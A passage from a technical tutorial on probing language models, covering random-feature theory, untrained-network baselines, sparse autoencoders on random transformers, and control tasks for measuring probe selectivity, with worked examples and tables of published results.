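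Adding one nonlinear feature solves this. Let r = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 for "not bad" and 0 for the other phrases. Then a + b − 2r is 1 for the two negative phrases and 0 for the two positive ones. A unit in a feed-forward layer has the same form as r, since it applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of its inputs. A random layer is unlikely to contain a unit that computes exactly r, but a linear combination of several random units can also separate the negative phrases from the positive ones.

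Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, turned this idea into a practical method. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel methods can learn complicated boundaries with it, but they become slow on large data sets because they compare many pairs of examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the comparisons with random features. For the Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between x and y, the procedure is:

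1. Draw D random directions ω from a normal distribution.
2. For each direction, compute cos(ω · x) and sin(ω · x).
3. Divide all the results by √D and fit an ordinary linear model to them.

For a single direction, the inner product of the features of x and y is cos(ω · (x − y)), whose average over random directions is exactly k(x, y). Averaging over many directions therefore gives a value close to k(x, y). For one pair of inputs, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), where D is the number of directions. With 1,000 directions, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 1.4%. The number of directions needed to keep the error below ε for all pairs in a bounded region at once is roughly proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by ε².

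A linear model on such features can match a full kernel method on some tasks but not others. On census data with 32,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht got an error of 14.9% with 500 random directions, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel classifier. On forest cover data, the error was 11.6% with 5,000 directions and 2.2% with the exact classifier. They found that these smooth features do worse on tasks that require memorizing many individual examples. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) later extended the analysis from sines and cosines to arbitrary random nonlinearities and bounded the test error in terms of the number of features and the size of the data set.

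Kutluozen and colleagues apply the same theory to probing. Suppose that each unit of a random layer has independently drawn weights ω and an output ψ(x; ω) that never exceeds K in size. The distribution of the weights determines a kernel, and the kernel determines a space of functions. A target z belongs to this space if it is a weighted average over all the units that the random draw could produce:

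z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) · ψ(x; ω)

Here β(ω) is the weight that the target puts on a unit. The norm of the target is the smallest root-mean-square size of β that works, and the proposition requires it to be at most some number R. Then a layer with

d ≥ K²R² / (εδ)

units has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a linear readout that predicts z with a mean squared error of at most ε.

An actual layer contains a random sample of d units. The proof constructs the readout by giving each unit the probe weight β(ω)/d. This makes the readout a sample average, so its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, like that of any average of independent draws.

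No part of this requires the network to have learned anything. But the result has limits that matter for language models:

- *The target must lie in the function space.* If the random features ignore word order, two sentences with the same words in a different order have identical features for every draw of the weights. No readout can then separate them, however wide the layer is.
- *The guarantee is asymptotic.* With K = 1, R = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for 8,000 units. With R = 20, it asks for 800,000. Fewer units may be enough, since this is only an upper bound, but the proposition does not promise a good readout at the width of a real model.
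- *A readout may exist without a probe finding it.* The proof uses the true β, while a probe has to estimate its weights from a limited number of labelled examples.

Simple targets can need far fewer units. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, about 100 random units were enough to recover two hidden coordinates. The proposition also applies most directly to a single wide layer, whereas each feed-forward block in a transformer expands the vector, applies the nonlinearity and then compresses the result back to the width of the hidden state, where the probe reads it.

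### Hidden states contract at initialization

The random vectors at the bottom of an untrained transformer are nearly orthogonal, but the hidden states at the top are not. Li and colleagues fed 2,000 random sequences through an untrained 12-layer GPT-2-style model and compared the hidden states of the last tokens. The average cosine similarity between unrelated sequences was 0.46. It fell to 0.25 without the attention layers and to about 0.0001 with only the attention layers.

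The nonlinearity causes the contraction. The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit's output is positive on average even if its input averages zero. The outputs for any two inputs therefore share a positive part. For a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π) and the average squared output is 1/2. The expected cosine between the outputs for two unrelated inputs is the square of the average output divided by the average squared output, which is 1/π, or about 0.32. The next weight matrix turns the shared part into a fixed direction that depends only on the random seed. Li and colleagues prove that the cosine keeps rising toward 1 as more of these layers are stacked without residual connections or normalization. For tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the cosine between unrelated inputs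 stays at zero.

Attention strengthens the contraction because averaging preserves what the vectors share and cancels much of what distinguishes them. In a simplified model, one ReLU layer followed by an average over 128 positions gave a cosine similarity of 0.98, while two ReLU layers gave 0.49. Residual connections slow the contraction because they keep adding the original, diverse inputs back.

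The contraction does less harm to a linear probe than these cosines suggest. Write each hidden state as h = s + r, where s is the shared part and r is specific to the input. The probe's score is

w · h + b = w · r + (w · s + b)

and the term in parentheses is the same for every input, so the intercept b can absorb it. If the hidden states have equal lengths, a cosine of 0.46 means that the shared part accounts for 46% of the squared length and leaves 54% for the differences between inputs. Difference vectors are not affected either, since the shared part cancels when one hidden state is subtracted from another.

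The contraction can still lower a probe's score if the probe has no intercept, a penalty keeps its weights small, or the optimizer stops early. Researchers can avoid most of this effect by subtracting the average hidden state before they fit the probe. Without this step, an untrained network might score badly for reasons unrelated to the information in its hidden states, which would make training look more important than it is.

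An untrained attention layer averages over all the words so far, so the word just before the current one makes up half of the average at position 2 but only 1% at position 100. Li and colleagues confirmed that the variance of the attention output at position i is proportional to 1/i. This suggests labels that depend on a neighboring word, such as the part of speech of "running" after "was" or "the", should be easier to decode near the beginning of a text.

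Training does not completely remove the initial geometry, so some of the structure in a trained network's hidden states is not learned. Li and colleagues trained small models on about 10 billion tokens and still found a weak correlation between the most biased dimensions of a trained model and those of the same model before training. They found no such correlation with a model that had a different seed.

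### Word order and composition remain hard to read

None of these mechanisms easily encodes properties that depend on how words combine. In the toy example, "great plot dull film" and "dull plot great film" have the same average vector, so no probe on that vector could identify which review praises the film.

Adding a position vector to each word vector does not help if the next step is an average, because the position vectors add the same total to every sentence of a given length. Wieting and Kiela tried position vectors in an encoder of this type and found no benefit. Many current models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys. This should also have little effect in an untrained network, because the products of queries and keys are already close to zero.

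A nonlinear layer can combine a word with its position before the averaging, and a random recurrent network combines each word with those before it. The output then contains information about word order, but in a form that is hard to use. A vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 100 million ordered pairs. A linear probe with 4,096 weights cannot give each pair its own score, and a data set of 100,000 sentences contains only a small fraction of the pairs. Unlike a random network, a trained network can group words, so that what it learns about one adjective before one noun carries over to others.

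### Early measurements on random sentence encoders

The most detailed measurements of these limits date from 2018 and 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. They concern sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector, most of them recurrent networks rather than transformers. The untrained encoders also took pretrained word vectors as input.

Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks from sentences of 5 to 28 words taken from books, with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences for each. They compared untrained encoders with encoders trained on tasks such as translation. One encoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that read the sentence in both directions and kept the largest value in each dimension. On the tense task, a linear probe scored 88.7% on the untrained version and 87.8% on a version trained to translate English into French. On the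 task of identifying the sequence of main phrases in a sentence, training raised the score from 68.8% to 80.5%.

In another task, the probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It scored 88.8% on the untrained network and 58.3% after translation training. An untrained network can be easier to decode than a trained one, particularly for surface properties that the training task does not require.

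Wieting and Kiela studied the untrained case more systematically. They compared three random encoders, all with 4,096 dimensions:

- a *random projection*, which multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and then takes the average or the maximum over the sentence;
- a *random LSTM*;
- an *echo state network*, a random recurrent network whose weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

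The random encoders' results were averaged over five seeds and compared with those of two trained encoders. InferSent was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, and SkipThought to reproduce the sentences before and after a given one. On ten practical tasks, such as sentiment and question classification, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought. The comparison with SkipThought was not entirely fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

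The tasks of Conneau and colleagues show where the random encoders fell short. All scores are percentages.

| Property to predict | Guessing | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | under 1 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
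| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Whether a word has been replaced | 50 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

The random projection scored highest on word content but no better than chance on swapped words, as expected of an encoder that ignores word order. The random recurrent networks encoded some information about order. The echo state network beat InferSent on swapped words, so a score above chance on a word-order task does not prove that training was responsible.

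Performance generally improved with more dimensions. The echo state network reached 92.2% on question classification with 24,576 dimensions, up from 87.9% with 4,096. This fits the theory of random features, but most language models that researchers probe have much narrower hidden states.

The two studies got very different results on detecting replaced words. Conneau and colleagues reported 73.0% for their untrained LSTM, while Wieting and Kiela reported 49.7% for theirs. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture had some useful bias, but they could not identify it and noted that the nonlinear version of their probe labelled 83% of the sentences as modified.

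A padding error may be a better explanation. Wieting and Kiela found that InferSent's original code padded sentences with zeros to equal length and included those zeros when it took the maximum. This replaced negative values with zero in some sentences but not others, depending on which sentences the code processed together. In a set of movie reviews, 23% of the vectors showed this effect, and 91% of those belonged to positive reviews, so a probe could predict the label partly from the error. With the error fixed, InferSent's accuracy on product reviews fell from 86.3% to 83.4%. Wieting and Kiela did not check whether the same error affected the replaced-word task, but even their trained encoders scored below 55% on it.

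The pretrained word vectors contributed a good deal to the random encoders' success. When Wieting and Kiela also randomized the word vectors, the best scores of the random projection and the random LSTM fell by an average of 5.4 points across the ten practical tasks. They fell by 8.6 points on movie reviews but only 1.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wieting and Kiela explain that a classifier can do little with a random vector for a word it has not seen before, but when comparing two sentences, it can still detect that both contain the same word.

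## Choosing the untrained network to compare against

Researchers use "untrained network" for several kinds of network, including ones with every weight redrawn at random and ones that keep part of the trained model. Each is a null model, a network built to lack the learned structure under test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several of them and notes that they help answer different questions. The table below adds the option of using no network.

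| Comparison | What remains from training | Question it answers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | The tokenizer only | How much does training add in total? | One run over the probing data per draw |
| Trained embeddings kept, layers redrawn | The embedding matrix | What do the trained layers add to the trained embeddings? | One run per draw |
| One block redrawn | Every other block | Does the score depend on what this block learned? | One run per draw, starting at that block |
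| Hidden states randomly rotated | Everything except the choice of axes | Does a result depend on individual coordinates? | One matrix multiplication |
| Very early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When does the property become decodable? | One run per checkpoint, if the developer saved any |
| No network | Nothing | How much can a probe read from the input alone? | Almost none |

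### Redrawing all the weights

For the most complete comparison, a researcher redraws all the weights from the distribution used to initialize them. The trained score minus the untrained score is the gain over the untrained network. This is the first comparison to run for the softmax explanation, because that explanation covers everything training creates, including the embeddings. Each draw requires no retraining, so it takes about as much compute as extracting the hidden states of the trained model.

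The difference between probe scores on trained and untrained networks varies a great deal between tasks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that generates molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, using the same 32,054 molecules. Probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained copy.

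*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) found the opposite for BART, a transformer that turned structured facts into sentences. The probe tried to detect from the encoder's output whether the sentence would leave out a fact. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.49 across five randomly initialized encoders, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper concludes that the trained encoder's results did not come from word identity alone.

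Some probes can also score at chance on an untrained transformer because its hidden states are so similar to one another that the probes fit them poorly. One way to check for this is to probe the same network for something it almost certainly contains, such as the identity of the current token. If that fails too, the original low score is only weak evidence about what training contributes.

### Keeping the trained embeddings

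Many studies keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them. Conneau and colleagues did this with their sentence encoders, and Voita and Titov used a version of ELMo with random orthonormal matrices above its word layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does the same in an experiment with place names.

This version tests only what the trained layers add, not the full effect of training, because the comparison network keeps the trained embedding matrix. If next-token training had placed past-tense verbs on one side of the embedding space, the comparison network would have the same arrangement. Subtracting its score would then remove part of the effect that the softmax explanation is supposed to explain.

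In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) measured both versions. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe predicts a grammatical label for one word in a sentence, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". They tested mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two transformers trained to fill in missing words in many languages.

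Their probe was a small network with 50 hidden units, fitted to 2,000 sentences per task. Its input was a learned weighted sum of the embedding layer and the 12 layers above it. Linear probes scored within 0.25 points of this probe on the trained models. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Representation | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
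| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Trained embedding layer alone | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Fully trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |

For mBERT, training as a whole added 23.4 points. A study that kept the trained embeddings would have reported 16.9 points and missed the other 6.5.

The table also suggests that 16.9 points overestimates what the trained layers add. A probe on the trained embedding layer alone reached 80.0%, so adding random layers lowered the score. The probe could have given those layers almost no weight, but it evidently did not learn to do so from 2,000 sentences. Compared with the embedding layer alone, the trained layers added 10.4 points in mBERT and 9.6 in XLM-RoBERTa. A researcher who keeps the trained embeddings should therefore also report the embedding layer's score.

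Acs and colleagues also tested where the random models' scores came from by masking the words before the target word, after it or on both sides, and, in a separate test, by shuffling the sentence. Each change moved the random models' accuracy by less than one point, so the probes relied mostly on the identity of the target word and hardly at all on its context.

Acs and colleagues decided not to use random models as baselines because a probe on such a model may pick up only low-level patterns. That is a good reason not to treat 67% as evidence of grammatical knowledge. But a probe on the trained model can use the same patterns, so a researcher who wants to know what training added still has to subtract what those patterns contribute.

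### Redrawing one block

A more local test randomizes one block and leaves the rest of the network trained. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) describes two ways to do this. The experimenter can restore the layer's values from before training or draw new random ones, then run the altered network without further training.

The probe has to read the hidden states at or above the altered block, since redrawing the weights of block 8 cannot affect layer 7. The order also matters when a researcher randomizes several blocks in turn. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tests visual explanations of image classifiers, randomizes layers one at a time and also cumulatively from the output downward. The cumulative order would not suit a probe in a middle layer, because the probe's score would stay the same until the randomization reached that layer.

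The score may drop sharply because the altered block computed the property, or because its random output disrupts the later blocks, which learned to work with the trained block's output. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because the residual connections carry information past the altered block.

Some of the disruption comes from the size of the new block's updates. If they are much larger than the old block's, they can dominate the hidden state. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) randomizes individual layers of image classifiers but leaves the normalization layers untouched to avoid such problems.

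### Rotating the hidden states

A random rotation leaves the network alone and changes only the axes of its hidden states. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) generated a rotation in a standard way, by filling a square matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applying the Gram–Schmidt method, which makes the columns perpendicular and gives each a length of 1. Multiplying every hidden state h by the resulting matrix Q rotates them all in the same way.

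This has no effect on an ordinary linear probe, because rotations preserve inner products:

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

For example, let h be (3, 1) and the probe weights w be (2, −1), which gives a score of 5. A quarter turn changes h to (−1, 3) and w to (1, 2), and the score is still 5. Every probe on the original hidden states therefore has a counterpart that makes the same predictions on the rotated ones.

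Refitting the probe on the rotated data finds this counterpart. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves this for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of w. Qw fits the rotated data exactly as well as w fits the original data, and it has the same length as w, so if w is the best solution before the rotation, Qw must be the best one after it.

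Ng also lists logistic regression without a penalty as invariant, provided that it has a single best solution. When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, larger weights always fit better, so there is no best solution. In that case, the invariance still holds for the limit that the weights approach as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero.

An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, depends on the axes. The weights (1, 0) have a penalty of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. The Adam optimizer can also cause small differences if training stops early, because it scales each coordinate's step separately.

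A refitted probe must therefore score the same after rotation, whatever the network learned. The old probe may fail on the rotated hidden states if it isn't refitted, but that failure is not evidence of learned structure. Rotation also preserves the angles between difference vectors, so it can't test whether they are parallel.

Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual units. Bau and colleagues counted how many visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, matched a single unit in a 256-unit layer of an image classifier. After a random rotation, the count fell by 80%, although the layer still contained the same information for classification.

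This drop does not occur in every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found no drop in two image networks that apply no activation function to the output of a residual connection, and the count rose in one of them. A transformer's hidden states are also sums with no activation function applied to them, so their individual coordinates may have no special meaning.

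### Using an early checkpoint

Some developers publish checkpoints saved during training, and those for the Pythia language models include one from step 0, before any learning. This checkpoint is the trained network's actual starting point, so it shares any traces of the random seed that survive training, such as the weak correlation that Li and colleagues found. However, it provides only one random draw.

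Checkpoints saved during training show when a property becomes decodable, but even a very early one can't replace an untrained network as the baseline. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) gave integers written in base 8 to the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia and fitted linear probes to the hidden state of the last digit. For two properties that depend on the last two digits, probe accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.94 in a randomly initialized network and 1.00 from step 1,000 onward. A researcher who used step 1,000 as the untrained baseline would have found no gain from training.

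The random network's scores fit the mechanisms described earlier. The probes had an accuracy of 1.00 on properties that depend only on the last digit, while random attention mixes the second-to-last digit with all the others.

### Leaving out the network

An input-only baseline shows whether the architecture contributes anything. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses one in a study of when language models begin to encode moral distinctions. The baseline is a text classifier based on weighted word counts, and the probe on the hidden states has to beat it by at least 10 percentage points. The choice of 10 points is a judgment, but a fixed margin at least prevents researchers from choosing one after they see the results.

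The baseline should receive the same information as the network. Word counts are too weak a baseline for a task that depends on word order, because they omit the order, which the network receives.

Random vectors are an even weaker baseline. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares real hidden states with vectors drawn from a normal distribution of the same variance. These vectors contain nothing about the text, so a probe on the real hidden states would do better even if it only recognized words. The comparison can reveal errors in the procedure, but it cannot show that a language model learned anything about narrative.

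Gomezjurado Gonzalez's main experiment used an input-only baseline and a random network. An encoder-decoder transformer learned one step of the Collatz map, which takes an integer n to T(n) = n/2 if n is even and T(n) = 3n + 1 if n is odd. The encoder read the digits of n in base 8, and the decoder wrote the digits of T(n).

After training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez averaged the final encoder states over all positions and fitted linear probes to the result. The same probes were fitted to a frozen random encoder and to digit indicators, a list with one entry for each digit value at each position. The table shows the probes' accuracy for two properties.

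| Representation | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Leading digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit indicators | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so it is easy to decode from any representation that preserves the digits and their positions. The random encoder preserves both, even though the probe reads an average over positions, because its nonlinear layers combine each digit with its position before the averaging. Short base-8 numbers have only a few dozen combinations of digit and position, while a language would have millions of combinations of word and position.

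Probes trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation. Every integer in the test set was new, so a probe could not use labels memorized for other integers. But the random encoder's perfect score also passes this check, so the check cannot show that training the network produced a score.

The leading digit of T(n) is harder because it depends on several digits at once. In base 8, 100 is written 144 and 101 is written 145. T(100) is 50, or 62 in base 8, while T(101) is 304, or 460 in base 8. Changing the last digit of n from 4 to 5 changes the leading digit of the result from 6 to 4. But going from 310 to 311 in base 8, which also changes the last digit from even to odd, leaves the leading digit of the result at 1. A linear probe on digit indicators cannot represent this dependence, because it adds a fixed score for each digit.

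The random encoder supplied many of the missing combinations and raised accuracy by 24.5 points. Training added another 14.3 points. If the study had used only the input-only baseline, all 38.8 points would have seemed to come from training. More than half of the gain from training was present at step 2,000, before the model began to generalize to new integers at about step 44,000.

The scores are averages over three probe seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016. This deviation does not measure how much the scores would vary across different random encoders.

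The advantage of the trained encoder also depended on the amount of labelled data. In a separate test, Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on top of it. With 1,000 training integers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on the trained encoder and 27% on the random one. With 50,000 integers, accuracy exceeded 98% on both encoders after 4,000 steps and was slightly higher on the random one, although the trained encoder had been trained only on shorter numbers.

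### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

The same problem affects methods that look for features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state by activating only a few of its many units. Researchers call these units latents and hope each one represents a recognizable concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

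- *Trained:* the ordinary model.
- *Redrawn with embeddings:* every weight matrix contains new random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- *Redrawn without embeddings:* the same, but the embedding and unembedding matrices stay trained.
- *Step 0:* the model's actual weights before training.
- *Noise control:* the trained model, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector in place of its embedding.

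To score each latent, another language model read examples of text in which the latent was active, wrote an explanation, and used that explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. In the larger models, the trained and random versions scored similarly, while the noise control stayed near chance. The difference between trained and random was clearer in the smallest model. The random versions were also often closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states.

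The noise control helps explain the result, because all its weights above the embeddings are trained but a word no longer has a consistent vector. The random transformers, which preserve word identity but have no trained layers, scored much better. One latent from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about sports shoes, tennis coaches or medical simulators. Such a latent is easy to explain, but it does not require the transformer to have learned anything.

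Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but generally stayed low in the random models. The trained models also had latents that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

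Their conclusion is therefore about the scores, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing that training produced. They measured the variation between seeds only for the smallest model, with five seeds, so the precision of the comparisons for the larger models is uncertain.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests what training the autoencoder adds by randomizing parts of it and keeping the transformer trained, so it cannot replace a comparison with an untrained transformer. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, but in only 21 when a probe had to predict a concept from a single latent.

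### Building a fair comparison

*Initialization scale.* An untrained network should use the real model's initialization, which may differ from a software library's default. The scale affects attention as well as the length of the hidden states. If the query and key weights are both five times larger, the products that determine attention are 25 times larger. A difference of 0.1 between two products, which makes one attention weight about 1.1 times the other, becomes 2.5 and makes it about 12 times the other. Random attention then concentrates on particular positions instead of averaging over all of them.

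Heap and colleagues found that models with weights redrawn at random to match the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did. Redrawing the weights this way can test whether their arrangement matters beyond their scale. But training determined that scale, so a redrawn model is not completely untrained. The step-0 model is the right baseline for measuring the total effect of training, and a redrawn model can show how much of that effect comes from the scale of the weights.

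Each seed should produce a new random network and a new probe, because repeating only the probe's training does not measure how much random networks differ from one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that with B random networks, the smallest p-value a simple comparison can give is 1/(B + 1). That minimum is about 0.17 for five networks and 0.048 for 20.

*Both networks should use the same tokenizer.* A tokenizer can reveal grammar before the network processes the text, for example by separating the ending "ed" from a verb. mBERT's tokenizer split the words that Acs and colleagues probed into 3.1 pieces on average, and XLM-RoBERTa's split them into 2.6. If the trained and untrained networks split words differently, the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the tokenizer.

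The trained and untrained networks should use the same pooling, the step that turns the hidden states of several tokens into one vector. An average over all positions, the last position, and the last piece of a word give the probe different information. In an untrained network, the last position mostly reflects the last token, while an average reflects all the tokens equally. Comparing an average from a trained model with the last position of an untrained one would therefore measure the effect of the pooling choice as well as the effect of training.

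## Building a control task and computing selectivity

If a probe scores 97% on a trained network and 96% on an untrained one, it may have reached both scores largely by memorizing each word's usual label. A control task measures how much the probe can memorize by giving each word type an arbitrary label.

### The recipe, worked by hand

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang build the control task and compute selectivity as follows:

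1. Draw a random label for each word type, independently, from the distribution of the real labels.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every word token has its type's label, whatever the context.
3. Fit a new probe of the same form, with the same settings, to the same hidden states.
4. Subtract the held-out accuracy on the control labels from the held-out accuracy on the real ones.

Suppose the corpus consists of the sentences "The run was long" and "They run the shop". They contain eight word tokens and six word types. Determiners, nouns and verbs each make up a quarter of the real labels, while adjectives and pronouns each make up an eighth. One random draw from that distribution could give these control labels:

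| Word token | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | verb |
| run | noun | determiner |
| was | verb | noun |
| long | adjective | verb |
| They | pronoun | noun |
| run | verb | determiner |
| the | determiner | verb |
| shop | noun | adjective |

"Run" has two real labels but only one control label. Context therefore helps with the real task and is useless for the control task.

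Suppose the held-out sentence is "They saw the long run". The probe for the real task labels all five words correctly, and the control probe labels three correctly: "they", "the" and "run". Their accuracies are 100% and 60%, so the selectivity is 40 percentage points.

Selectivity can also be negative. A look-up table that ignores context could learn all six control labels perfectly, but on the real task it would give "run" the same label whether it was a noun or a verb.

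Drawing from the real distribution keeps the label frequencies only roughly the same in both tasks, because a frequent word gets the same label at every occurrence. In the example, three of the eight control labels are "verb" and none is "pronoun". A single draw can therefore make the control task somewhat easier or harder, which is a good reason to average over several. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fit three control probes for each layer with different seeds. Nearly all the variation between seeds in the directions the probes learned came from the control probes.

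### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a perfect memorizer cannot know the control label of a word that it has never seen. If s is the share of held-out tokens whose type occurs in the training data, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the others, the highest accuracy to expect is

s + (1 − s) · c

In the example, "saw" is the only new word, so s is 0.8. Guessing one of the three most common labels for it is right a quarter of the time, so the ceiling on control task accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The real task doesn't have this ceiling, because a probe can use the context to classify "saw" as a verb.

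The ceiling in Hewitt and Liang's newspaper data must be at least 95.5%, since one of their nonlinear probes reached that score. Their linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached only 71.2%. The linear probe cannot store an arbitrary label for every word type, but it can reach that score by learning only the labels of the most frequent types.

According to Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. In a vocabulary of 40,000 types that followed this law exactly, the 1,000 most common types would account for 67% of all tokens and the 2,000 most common for 73%. A probe that had learned the control labels of only the one or two thousand most common words would score around 70%. A real probe's errors would not be confined to the rarer words, but the estimate shows that a probe can reach 71.2% accuracy without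 learning the labels of most words.

### How the choice of probe changes selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with nonlinear ones on ELMo's first layer. The nonlinear probe in the table has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default. All scores are percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
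| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Switching from the linear to the nonlinear probe added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task. The nonlinear probe's slightly higher tagging score may therefore come from its greater capacity, so it is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

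A rank limit of 10 forces the linear probe to compress each hidden state to 10 numbers before predicting a label. The limit lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on the real task but by 7.2 on the control task. Grammatical categories fit into a few dimensions because many words share them, but arbitrary labels for thousands of words do not. Cutting the nonlinear probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 had a similar effect.

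Dropout, which sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. Setting 40% to zero, as in the table, made the linear probe more selective but the nonlinear probe slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect on the selectivity of tagging probes.

Weight decay, a penalty on large probe weights, was most useful in a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "The cat saw the dog", "cat" depends on "saw". The answer is a position in the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang could not assign each word type a fixed label. Instead, they gave each type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

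The default nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real version of this task and 93.0% on the control version, for a selectivity of −0.7. With a weight decay of 0.1, the scores fell to 90.5% and 84.3%, and selectivity rose to 6.2. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 without any adjustment but reached only 89.0% on the real task. The most selective probes may therefore be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

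Selective and unselective probes also made different mistakes. The nonlinear tagging probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct label was singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun into a category that ELMo did not represent there.

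### A small accuracy gain and a large selectivity gain

The comparison most relevant to training uses an untrained recurrent network that reads the same trained word vectors as ELMo, so only its recurrent layers are random. Hewitt and Liang report the accuracy and selectivity of a linear probe on this network and on both of ELMo's layers. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the probe's accuracy on the control task, which is 96.3 − 20.6 = 75.7 for the untrained network.

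| Network | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer is just 0.3 points better than the untrained network. Its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. The two differences are related by

selectivity gain = accuracy gain − change in control accuracy

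which here gives 10.8 = 0.3 − (−10.5). About 97% of the selectivity gain comes from a lower score on arbitrary labels, and only 3% from better tagging.

Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity and must use properties that emerged in training. Their results give some support to this. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so if the probes tagged mainly by recognizing individual words, their tagging accuracy should have fallen too, but it did not.

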